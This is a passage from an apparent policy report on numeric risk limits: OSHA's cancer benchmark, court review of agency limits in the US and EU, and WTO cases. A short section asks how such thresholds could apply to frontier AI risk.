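But the estimates take years to produce. In the mid-1990s OSHA chose seven substances for new limits, studied them for several years and then dropped the project, partly because finishing the economic and technical analysis would have taken too many resources. By 2014 it had limits for about 470 substances, most unchanged since 1971. Some of the delay comes from the feasibility findings, so abandoning the benchmark would not remove all of it.

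Risk analysts have criticized the figure. In the formaldehyde case, the D.C. Circuit cited a 1986 article by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who argued that cautious risk assessments distort regulation. If analysts build more caution into one estimate than another, two substances with the same estimated risk of one in a thousand may kill very different numbers of people.

Others think the threshold is too lax. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency that recommends exposure limits but cannot enforce them, used one in a thousand for most of its recommendations after 1995. *NIOSH Chemical Carcinogen Policy* (Whittaker, Rice and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with one extra cancer per 10,000 workers over 45 years. The Environmental Protection Agency also uses one in 10,000 as a benchmark for some air pollutants. Feasibility had shaped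 NIOSH's old figure too. Whittaker and colleagues explained that NIOSH chose it because many workplaces could measure and achieve it, and that better sensors, ventilation and controls had since made lower exposures possible. NIOSH calls the new limit a starting point for further reductions and says that most carcinogens have no known safe level.

NIOSH's limit can be less than a tenth of OSHA's, because NIOSH bases it on a cautious estimate of the risk, similar to the estimates that OSHA played down for formaldehyde. If no instrument can measure a concentration that low, NIOSH sets its limit at the lowest level that can be measured.

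*What Is an Acceptable Risk of Cancer Due to Occupational Exposure* (Dankovic and Whittaker, 2015) cited lifetime rates of 1 to 2 deaths at work per 1,000 workers in jobs that most people consider low-risk, such as shop work. A substance at OSHA's threshold would add roughly as much risk as a shop worker already faces at work. The paper also found that the risk accepted under national carcinogen policies ranged from 1 in 100,000 in Sweden to 4 in 1,000 in the Netherlands, and concluded that risks up to "perhaps" 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable.

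OSHA (2006) made a similar comparison for chromium. The risk at its new limit overlapped the rate of fatal injuries in mining and clearly exceeded the rate in manufacturing. But OSHA warned that such comparisons are difficult, because an industry's death rate covers many hazards, while the chromium estimate leaves out the other hazards a welder faces, such as falls from scaffolds.

### Moving the number to AI

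A risk of one in a thousand over 45 years is about 2.2 in 100,000 per year. That is roughly a fifth of the highest annual risk that Britain's HSE would tolerate for a member of the public, and about 22 times the level it calls broadly acceptable. The figure is the risk to one worker, who is paid to be near the hazard and has at least some chance to learn about it, though that chance can be poor. OSHA's chromium rule required employers to tell workers their exposure readings only when these exceeded the limit, and the Third Circuit ruled against OSHA on that point. People harmed by a frontier AI model may never have used it, and nobody pays them for the risk or asks whether they accept it.

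The more serious problem is that the threshold applies to individual risk. Suppose an AI system might cause a disaster that killed a million Americans at random, out of about 340 million. If it happened, each person would have a 1 in 340 chance of dying. The disaster could therefore have a 34 percent chance of happening over 45 years before anyone's own risk reached one in a thousand. That is a little under 1 percent a year, around forty times the frequency at which HSE considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable.

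The one-in-a-thousand threshold could also stop a regulator from acting if it were used as OSHA uses it. If the same disaster had a 10 percent chance of happening, each person's risk would be about 1 in 3,400, and a developer could argue that this was not significant. The regulator could reply that the Benzene plurality left room to count total deaths instead, and that the requirement to show significant risk comes from a workplace safety statute, which does not govern AI in general. A legislature could avoid this dispute by defining the covered risk by both its probability and the number of people harmed.

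Extinction is a special case because everyone would die, so each person's risk would equal the chance of the event. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many people are comfortable with odds of human extinction far above the guidelines that protect individual lives. The comparison is sound for individual risk, since a 1 percent chance of extinction over 45 years would put every living person at ten times OSHA's threshold. It leaves out whatever is worse about losing everyone at once.

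Proposals for AI risk limits have other models to draw on. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank CFG, looks to nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where government agencies commonly define acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example tied to a specific event, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper leaves both amounts blank. This form suits large accidents better than OSHA's because it states the size of the harm.

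Filling in the blanks would be difficult. For formaldehyde, OSHA had decades of industrial use to draw on, a study of more than 26,000 workers and a controlled experiment, and the estimates still differed by a factor of 1,500. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems causing mass casualties. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds are hard to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that developers base most decisions on capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do to count as too dangerous, and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

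## Defending a numeric limit when a court reviews it

A regulator that has shown a significant risk must still defend the limit it sets. It can lose even when the judges agree with it about the danger, because they examine how it chose the number.

### Hard-look review in the airbag case

The leading example of hard-look review is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court reviewed a decision to abandon a car-safety rule. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, to protect people who don't buckle up. NHTSA expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags and estimated that the rule could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, however, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and owners would be able to detach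 most of these belts permanently. NHTSA decided that it could no longer count on a significant benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion, so it revoked the rule, and insurers sued.

The Court examined how NHTSA had used its evidence on automatic belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual belts wore theirs. NHTSA gave the surveys little weight because the cars with automatic belts would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The Court deferred to that judgment because deciding how far a field study applies to other drivers is a job for experts.

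The Court then asked whether NHTSA's conclusion followed from the evidence. NHTSA had said that it could not reliably predict even a 5-point rise in the percentage of people wearing belts, and the appeals court had put the rise needed to justify the cost at 13 points. But a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and many of them might have left an automatic belt attached. NHTSA had not addressed this possibility. The Court wrote that an agency may act despite serious uncertainty, but must explain the evidence it does have and cannot merely recite "substantial uncertainty".

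The Court's first objection, however, was that NHTSA had ignored an obvious alternative. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, or belts that do not detach. It had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. Agencies don't have to consider every conceivable option, but this one was already part of the rule. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against it in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The Court disregarded these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself.

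The Justices were unanimous about airbags but split five to four on detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist thought NHTSA had adequately explained that belt use would rise too little to justify the cost. In a passage that Pierce (2026) quotes, he added that a new administration may reasonably reappraise a rule's costs and benefits. The majority left NHTSA free to revoke the rule again with better reasons. Instead, the government required the devices in all new cars, phasing them in from September 1986, according to a Justice Department court filing.

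### Predictions at the frontier of science

Eighteen days before the airbag decision, the Supreme Court upheld a much bolder assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that buried high-level nuclear waste would never leak, though it admitted this was uncertain because water might enter the repository and carry radioactive material out. An appeals court held that the boards had to be free to consider that uncertainty when they licensed a plant. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none.

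Justice O'Connor gave three reasons. The NRC made the assumption for a limited purpose and was not using it to choose a disposal site or method. The figure was also one entry in a table that overstated environmental harm elsewhere, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository closed. Finally, the NRC was predicting "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

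Agency lawyers like to quote only the third reason, which leaves out the analysis behind the NRC's expert judgment. Its staff had traced how contaminated water would flow from a failed repository and found the consequences insignificant. The NRC also published the uncertainties and explained why they would not change the decision to license any particular plant. NHTSA, by contrast, had treated uncertainty as a sufficient reason in itself.

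*Environmental Decisionmaking*, an article that discusses the same litigation, criticises this "super-deferential" approach. It argues that technical judgments and ethical choices are intertwined in environmental standards of proof. Deciding how sure to be before calling a repository safe is partly an ethical choice, and neither geologists nor judges have special authority over it. O'Connor wrote that such questions belong to Congress, the agencies, the states and ultimately the public.

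### Numbers that Congress had ruled out

Deference on scientific questions does not help an agency that has applied the wrong legal test. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the FDA's approval of two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA proposed to ignore any risk below one in a million.

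Judge Williams, who later wrote the formaldehyde opinion, agreed that the risks were trivial. He compared a one-in-a-million risk to eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days. But the Delaney Clause in the color additives law barred any dye found "to induce cancer in man or animal". The neighbouring provision let the FDA weigh factors such as probable exposure when it assessed other hazards. Congress had considered and rejected similar flexibility for carcinogens, so the court struck down the approvals "with some reluctance".

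The best argument for an exception was that the ban might make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm. Williams acknowledged this but still found no exception. But small risks add up across a large market. If all 240 million Americans had faced the worst-case risk estimated for Red No. 19, about 27 would have developed cancer from it over their lifetimes. The same calculation for Orange No. 17 gives about one-eightieth of a case.

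A statute can also control the period over which an agency measures risk. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set radiation limits for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The limits had to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy advised EPA to apply its limit at the time of greatest risk, which might come hundreds of thousands of years after burial. It found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. EPA stopped at 10,000 years anyway, arguing that longer projections were too unreliable to base regulation on and that other programmes used the same period.

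In Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the cut-off, which Nevada had challenged. The judges said the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the Academy's advice and adjusted it for policy reasons. They did not decide whether 10,000 years was reasonable in itself. In its revised rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), EPA kept its limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. From then until one million years, it allowed nearly seven times as much, 100 millirem a year, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *EPA Issues Final Yucca Mountain Radiation Standards* (2008).

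### Deciding what is safe before counting the cost

The Clean Air Act once required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety". For vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic, EPA chose the lowest emissions the best available technology could achieve. EPA never said what risk would remain at that limit. At oral argument, its lawyer accepted that if a pollutant was certain to cause harm at 100 ppm, EPA could set the limit at 99 ppm when going lower would cost far too much.

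In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), usually called the Vinyl Chloride decision, the D.C. Circuit rejected this method. It also rejected the environmental group's argument that EPA had to eliminate all emissions of any carcinogen without a known safe level, which would have shut down whole industries. The court required EPA to first decide, considering only health, what level was "safe", meaning that the remaining risk was acceptable "in the world in which we live". EPA could then set a stricter limit to provide the margin of safety, and here it could consider cost and feasibility.

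The court left the number to EPA, which proposed four ways to choose it. EPA could judge each case on all the health evidence, cap the expected number of cancers at one a year, or cap the risk to the most exposed person at either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The final policy, in EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), combined elements of all four. EPA would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for someone who breathed the highest concentration near a plant all day for 70 years. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million.

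EPA's figure of one in 10,000 over 70 years is about 1.4 in a million per year, slightly above the level Britain's HSE calls broadly acceptable and about a fifteenth of the annual risk at OSHA's one-in-a-thousand threshold. EPA called the figure a benchmark, "not a rigid line". A lower risk could still be unacceptable if it affected enough people, so EPA also counted expected cases and considered how strong the evidence was. EPA (1988) had said it would not apply the framework to its other programmes, because the court had interpreted only one statute.

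EPA applied the policy to several sources of benzene. It ordered better controls on storage tanks, where the highest individual risk might have been 4 in 10,000. It required no further controls on one group of chemical plants because their highest individual risk was 2 in 100,000 and they would cause about one cancer every 300 years nationwide. Further controls would have cost $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1 percent, or more than $6 billion per cancer prevented.

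In 1990 Congress changed the law so that EPA first sets technology-based limits and later checks whether the remaining risk requires stricter ones. Congress preserved the 1989 approach for that later check, and in 2008 the D.C. Circuit upheld the approach against a claim that the law required reducing risk to one in a million.

### When the agency has to count costs

In 1989 EPA banned almost all asbestos products under a different statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Act let EPA regulate an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban, applying a "substantial evidence" standard that it considered stricter than the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test.

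EPA had compared a total ban with no further action. It had not estimated how many lives warning labels or tighter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. Its five alternatives were all bans that differed only in their starting dates. The court held that EPA had to start with the mildest option and work upwards, showing that each would fall short. This reading follows the words "least burdensome", but it could require a huge amount of analysis. The statute listed seven kinds of restriction and EPA had considered 39 products, which makes 273 pairs to assess even without combining restrictions. According to *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, EPA had estimated the cancers avoided and the cost of a ban for only 31 of the products.

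The court also criticised EPA's calculations. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million per life. By comparison, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved* put the cost of NHTSA's airbag and automatic-belt rule at $300,000 per life, in 1984 dollars. EPA replied that its asbestos figures covered only 13 years and that the ban would save more lives later. The court answered that an agency cannot choose a short period and then use the uncounted benefits to justify almost any cost. A longer period might not have justified the pipe ban, because it would have added costs as well as lives saved.

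The judges also wanted EPA to discount future deaths (give them less weight than immediate ones) from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure, as EPA had done. The choice matters a great deal for asbestos because disease may take decades to appear. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death 25 years after exposure counts for slightly less than half as much under the court's method as under EPA's.

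The Supreme Court extended the duty to consider costs in Michigan v. EPA (2015). Congress had told EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost, although it considered cost later when it set the limits. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and that cutting the hazardous pollutants would bring $4 million to $6 million a year in measurable benefits. It estimated a further $37 billion to $90 billion a year in benefits from cuts in other pollution. Five Justices held that no reasonable agency could call a rule "appropriate" while ignoring its cost. They did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or decide whether the benefits from cutting other pollution counted. The four dissenters thought it enough that EPA had considered costs before the rule was complete.

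Some statutes require an agency to consider cost, others forbid it, and the Vinyl Chloride decision allows it only at the second step. An agency that copies a method that succeeded under a different programme may therefore lose in court solely because the rules on cost are different.

### Findings that leave out part of the risk

The Eleventh Circuit (1992) struck down OSHA's rule setting limits for 428 workplace chemicals, largely because OSHA had not shown how much risk each substance posed. In a passage that a later court quoted, it said that "mere conclusory statements" were inadequate. OSHA had good reason to regulate the chemicals together. ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a summary of the case, notes that the agency had previously issued only 24 substance-specific standards under its normal procedure. At that pace, about four every three years, 428 would have taken more than three centuries.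 Even so, OSHA might have saved some limits by making proper findings for the most dangerous chemicals first.

New York v. NRC (2012) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's conclusion that nuclear plants could safely store spent fuel on site for 60 years after their licences expired. The fuel sits in pools of water and could catch fire if a pool drained. The NRC found such a fire very unlikely but did not examine how much harm it would do. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency must consider both probability and consequences unless the probability is effectively zero.

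The requirement makes sense because a low probability doesn't show that a risk is small unless the size of the disaster is also known. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing ten people means an average of one death every 100,000 years, but if the same event would kill 100,000 people, the average is one death every ten years. In Baltimore Gas, the NRC's staff had modelled what would happen if the agency's optimistic assumption proved wrong. The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it redid the spent-fuel analysis, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in 2016.

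### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Since Loper Bright, an agency cannot defend a limit just by showing that its reading of an ambiguous statute is reasonable. EPA lost the Vinyl Chloride and Yucca Mountain cases even though judges then deferred to such readings. The change is a greater threat to limits that survived partly because of that deference, including EPA's 1-in-10,000 benchmark in 2008. But if Congress uses a flexible word such as "appropriate", the agency may still have discretion, and the judge enforces the outer bounds of that discretion and checks the agency's reasoning.

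Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should decide for themselves what a statute means, but remain highly deferential when they review an agency's reasoning. If courts mix the two tasks, a judge could use hard-look review to reject a number they dislike, or could give an agency's legal reading the deference that Loper Bright abolished.

The Supreme Court did not look especially deferential in Ohio v. EPA (2024). EPA had set limits on smog-forming emissions for industry in 23 states, but lower courts blocked a related EPA action in 12 of them. The Justices put the limits on hold by five votes to four because the majority thought EPA had probably failed to explain in the rule why the same limits made sense if fewer states took part. EPA may well have had a good explanation. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that it had based the limits on the cost-effectiveness of pollution controls, which did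 not seem to depend on the number of states.

In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah, the Supreme Court instead told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of environmental reviews. It also said that a flaw in a review does not automatically invalidate the project. The decision weakens New York v. NRC as a precedent because both cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to prevent it. The decision is less useful to an agency defending an enforceable limit under a statute that specifies how much protection the agency must provide.

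### Does review improve limits or delay them?

Supporters of close review can point to the airbag case, in which NHTSA had been ready to give up a rule that, in the form it later adopted, was expected to save 1,850 lives a year. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) followed up cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers won major changes about 40 percent of the time. Sending a case back therefore often changes the substance of the agency's decision, though the study could not show whether the changed decisions were better.

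Critics argue that the fear of losing in court makes agencies spend years on analysis or avoid rulemaking altogether, a problem they call ossification. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that the significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The experts it consulted blamed demanding judicial review, but also procedural requirements and shifting priorities. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2012) examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found no serious or widespread slowdown. This is good evidence against a general paralysis of government, but weaker evidence about limits on toxic substances, which need far more scientific evidence than most Interior rules.

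Studies of finished rules also miss rules that agencies never attempt. Rothschild (2024) notes that after losing the asbestos case, EPA never again tried to use the same power to ban a chemical already on the market. People disagree about why, but some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the statute's cost-benefit requirement. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported into the country.

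The court's choice of remedy also matters. OSHA (1993) explained that its new chemical limits stayed in force while the government considered an appeal. When the government decided not to appeal, the old limits returned, even for hundreds of chemicals that nobody had challenged. Overall, the evidence suggests that close review slows health standards, though nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the statutes and politics. The harm is greatest when a court cancels protections that it could have left in place while the agency repaired its reasoning.

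### A checklist for a limit that would survive

1. Start from the words of the statute. List what it requires the agency to consider and what it forbids, and if safety depends on health alone, settle the acceptable risk before discussing cost.
2. Say whose risk the number describes, at what exposure and for how long. Report how many people face each level of risk and how many cases to expect among them.
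3. For a possible disaster, estimate the probability and the harm separately. Leave out the harm only if the probability is effectively zero.
4. Where the estimates span a range, explain why the limit is still justified if the true figure lies near either end.
5. Compare the chosen limit with at least one stricter and one looser limit, and with any option already in the existing rule.
6. If costs count, measure them over the same period as the benefits, and make that period long enough to include diseases that appear decades later. Check whether likely substitutes are more dangerous.
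7. Make a separate finding for each hazard. State which limits should remain if a court strikes down the others, and why they would still make sense.
8. Present the number as a benchmark if the statute allows it, and say what evidence would justify a departure.
9. Answer every serious objection in the published decision.

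## Justifying precaution before European and WTO judges

OSHA lost the Benzene case because it lowered the limit without first proving a significant risk. European authorities can often act without such proof. The EU's treaties base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which EU judges have also applied to health. The principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled, but they still need evidence and can lose in court if they have only a suspicion. Governments that restrict imports may also have to defend themselves at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules on food and disease leave less room for precaution.

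### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

For decades European farmers added small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to animal feed because it made livestock grow faster. Denmark banned it in January 1998. Danish authorities feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the drug, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that related antibiotics would then stop working on patients. Researchers had evidence for parts of this chain, including an experiment on live rats, but nobody had shown that a patient had been harmed this way.

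The European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted a scientific committee on animal nutrition, which concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, nevertheless banned the drug throughout the EU that December. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban until the case was over. The court's president refused, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

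In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the ban. It ruled that independent experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. The political institutions then decide how much risk society should accept because, unlike the experts, they answer to the public.

According to *Precautionary Principle*, a case note on the judgment, the court said that a risk assessment need not provide "conclusive scientific evidence" that the danger is real, but that a ban cannot rest on "mere conjecture". The Council could not insist on zero risk either, since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm. The judges did not name a minimum probability.

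Pfizer's best point was that the Council had overruled its own scientific committee. The court held that the Council could do so if its reasons were of at least the same scientific standard as the committee's opinion, and found that they were. The committee had not ruled out the transfer of resistance, and several international and national bodies had recommended phasing out feed antibiotics of this kind. The judges looked only for a manifest error, so they did not have to decide which scientists were right.

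In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Council had banned another feed antibiotic without consulting the committee. The court allowed this as an exception because the Council had enough scientific material from other sources. An authority therefore has wide discretion once it has respectable scientific support, even if its official advisers disagree or have not given an opinion.

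### Bayer and the bees

In March 2012 *Science* published two studies concluding that ordinary levels of neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, could considerably harm honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reassessed three of these chemicals and in January 2013 reported many gaps in the data and high acute risks from several uses, for example from dust that drifts off treated maize seed during sowing. Four months later the Commission banned most uses on around 100 crops outside greenhouses, and all amateur use. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the ban and lost in the General Court in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). Bayer appealed to the EU's highest court and lost again in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

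The legal criterion was harm to colonies, but the strongest evidence concerned individual bees. Everyone accepted that the two were linked. Nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger, and the EU courts held that the Commission did not have to wait for an answer. They thus counted the gap in knowledge against the producer, whereas the US Supreme Court had counted a similar gap, over benzene's effects at low exposures, against OSHA.

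EU pesticide law requires a producer to show that a substance is safe enough before the Commission approves it. To restrict the substance later, the Commission must present "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still meets the approval criteria. The producer must then prove that it does. Bayer argued that a chemical already on the market deserved a higher standard of proof than a new one, but the Court of Justice disagreed. It also held that the Commission need not wait for studies in progress or give Bayer time to fill gaps in the evidence. Nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment, the Court held, because the precautionary principle applies when knowledge is incomplete.

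The dispute over leaf sprays shows how the General Court distinguished a reasonable assumption from conjecture. EFSA had assessed only treated seeds and granules, but the Commission also banned most spraying, on the assumption that it posed similar risks. The court found the studies on both sides too weak to justify assuming that the insecticide could travel down through the plant from the leaves. But it considered it reasonable to assume that spray could land on the soil, enter the roots and spread upwards, and it upheld the ban on spraying on that basis.

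The Commission had no figures on how often gardeners misused the products when it banned amateur use. Bayer claimed that a survey showed some 80 percent of people always or mostly read the label, but the General Court checked the survey and found that the figure was 66 percent. Given how toxic the chemicals were to bees, the court held that the other 34 percent justified a ban. It added that political institutions may consider how easily they can enforce instructions when they decide what risk is acceptable.

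The Commission also had to consider the drawbacks of its ban, but it did not have to calculate them precisely. Bayer complained that officials had reduced an industry study to four bullet points. The General Court held that the Commission only needed to know the main effects of acting and of not acting, because the precautionary principle applies when not all effects can be calculated. But on the same day in 2018, the court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF, because the Commission had not assessed their effects at all.

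The Commission no longer needs new scientific knowledge to start reviewing an approval. It still needs solid evidence of a risk to restrict a product, although the ruling on sprays allows it to extend a well-supported concern to uses that EFSA has not studied. After the 2021 judgment, a Bayer spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2021) that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. That is roughly right about starting a review but exaggerates the power to restrict a product.

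### When doubt forbids a permit

In Pfizer and Bayer, an authority wanted to restrict something, but sometimes EU law requires an authority to refuse permission. In the Court of Justice's *Case C-127/02* (2004), usually called Waddenzee, two conservation groups challenged Dutch licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area for birds. The EU's Habitats Directive requires a government to assess any project that might significantly affect such a site. The court held that the government may then approve the project only if it has made certain that the project will not harm the site. According to the official summary reproduced by InforMEA, a portal for environmental law, this means that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harmful effects.

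Under this test, the same uncertain study that would only allow the Commission to restrict a pesticide would require a government to refuse a fishing licence. The test is still possible to meet, because a doubt needs some scientific basis to count as "reasonable". The Directive also lets a government approve a harmful project for reasons of overriding public interest if there is no alternative and the government compensates for the damage to the network of protected sites.

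Courts can also use the precautionary principle to annul an approval. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, describes the principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because a field study had recorded an operator exposed above the level the Commission itself treated as acceptable. Having a published threshold made the approval much easier to challenge. When the evidence is less clear-cut, campaigners often lose. Pesticide Action Network Europe argued that renewing the approval of the insecticide cypermethrin breached the precautionary principle, but the General Court rejected its case in February 2024, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Case Law* (2024).

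In 2025 the EU courts found errors in both lenient and strict regulatory decisions. In February the General Court held that the Commission could not automatically extend expiring pesticide approvals without checking whether the manufacturer had contributed to the delay in reassessing them. In August the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a rule that had classified some powdered forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. It criticised the General Court for choosing its own value for the density of the particles, but agreed that the EU's scientific committee had overlooked relevant factors in evaluating the main study. Checking whether experts considered the relevant factors, without substituting the court's own scientific judgement, is close to American hard-look review.

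### Kalkar and the risks that citizens must bear

A nuclear reactor raises a harder problem than a pesticide, because no one can make a catastrophic accident impossible. In 1972 the German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A farmer living within a mile of the site sued. The case reached the Federal Constitutional Court because a lower court thought parliament, rather than officials, should have decided whether to accept the dangers of this new technology.

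In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The judges thought this flexible wording protected people better than a fixed limit, because safety requirements would rise as knowledge improved. They also held that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm becomes more serious. The court did not set a ratio, but if the probability had to fall in exact proportion to the harm, an accident that could kill 10,000 people would have to be a thousand times less likely than one that could kill ten.

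Instead, the court drew the line at "practical reason". A licence is lawful only if, according to the state of science and technology, an accident of this kind is practically out of the question. The court reasoned that uncertainties beyond that threshold come from the limits of human knowledge. Because nobody can escape them, all citizens must bear them as a burden that society may fairly impose. Wallenfels (2023) quotes this passage in *Gefahr und allgemeines Lebensrisiko*, a study of everyday risk in German law. German lawyers call these uncertainties residual risk. The court later applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, as Kersten (2012) notes in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*.

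The weak point is the phrase "practically out of the question", which sets no number that an engineer could design to or a neighbour could dispute. It also treats the risk as inescapable, although the country could avoid it by not building the reactor. The court answered that parliament had chosen nuclear power, bore the political responsibility for it, and might have to reconsider if circumstances changed. Parliament did so after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, voting by 513 to 79 to close Germany's remaining reactors. According to Kersten, the government's ethics commission observed that people's perception of the risks had changed, but the risks themselves had not. The government had already abandoned the Kalkar reactor in 1991, and it never went into operation.

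German judges do sometimes accept numerical assessments of risk. In 2009 an administrative court in Hesse reviewed the expansion of Frankfurt airport. Consultants had looked at airports that already had permission and inferred that an annual risk of death of one in 33,300 was acceptable for someone in a nearby residential area. They expected a risk of one in 62,895 in the worst-affected area, and the court approved the plan. The consultants' threshold is about a third of the highest annual risk that Britain's HSE would tolerate for a member of the public. But a resident exposed to that level of risk for 45 years would have about a 1.4 in 1,000 chance of being killed, which OSHA would call significant for a worker.

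The method assumes that society accepts a risk because nobody has yet moved to reduce it. Wallenfels found that the Hesse court misdescribed the figure of one in 33,300 in a later case about wind turbines. The court cited it as the chance of suffering "a traffic or other accident", although it was originally the threshold for deaths from a plane crashing onto homes. At least three other courts copied the mistake.

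### Hormones, salmon, apples and modified crops at the WTO

Governments might restrict imports in the name of health when their aim is to protect their own farmers. The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) is meant to expose such protectionism. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and certain dangers in food, such as additives and toxins. A government must base such a rule on a risk assessment and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a provisional rule based on the information available, but the government must look for better information and review the rule within a reasonable time.

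In EC–Hormones (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, wrote that the SPS Agreement reflects the precautionary principle in places, including Article 5.7, but that the principle does not override the duty to assess the risk. It declined to decide whether the principle had become a general rule of international law. Much of its reasoning favoured regulators. They need not quantify the risk or show that it reaches a minimum level. They may rely on qualified scientists who hold a minority view, and they may consider how farmers actually use hormones as well as the instructions on the label.

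Europe lost because its evidence was too general. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but not that residues in meat from treated cattle did. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that such meat would give breast cancer to about one woman in a million, or roughly 190 women in the EU at the time. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because Lucier had not based it on specific studies of meat residues, not because it found the number too small.

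Europe kept the ban after losing. WTO judges cannot annul a national law, but they can authorise the winner to retaliate, and the United States imposed extra tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year. Europe then produced new risk assessments, which led to more litigation. In 2008 the Appellate Body said that WTO panels, which hear disputes first, should ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support a risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct.

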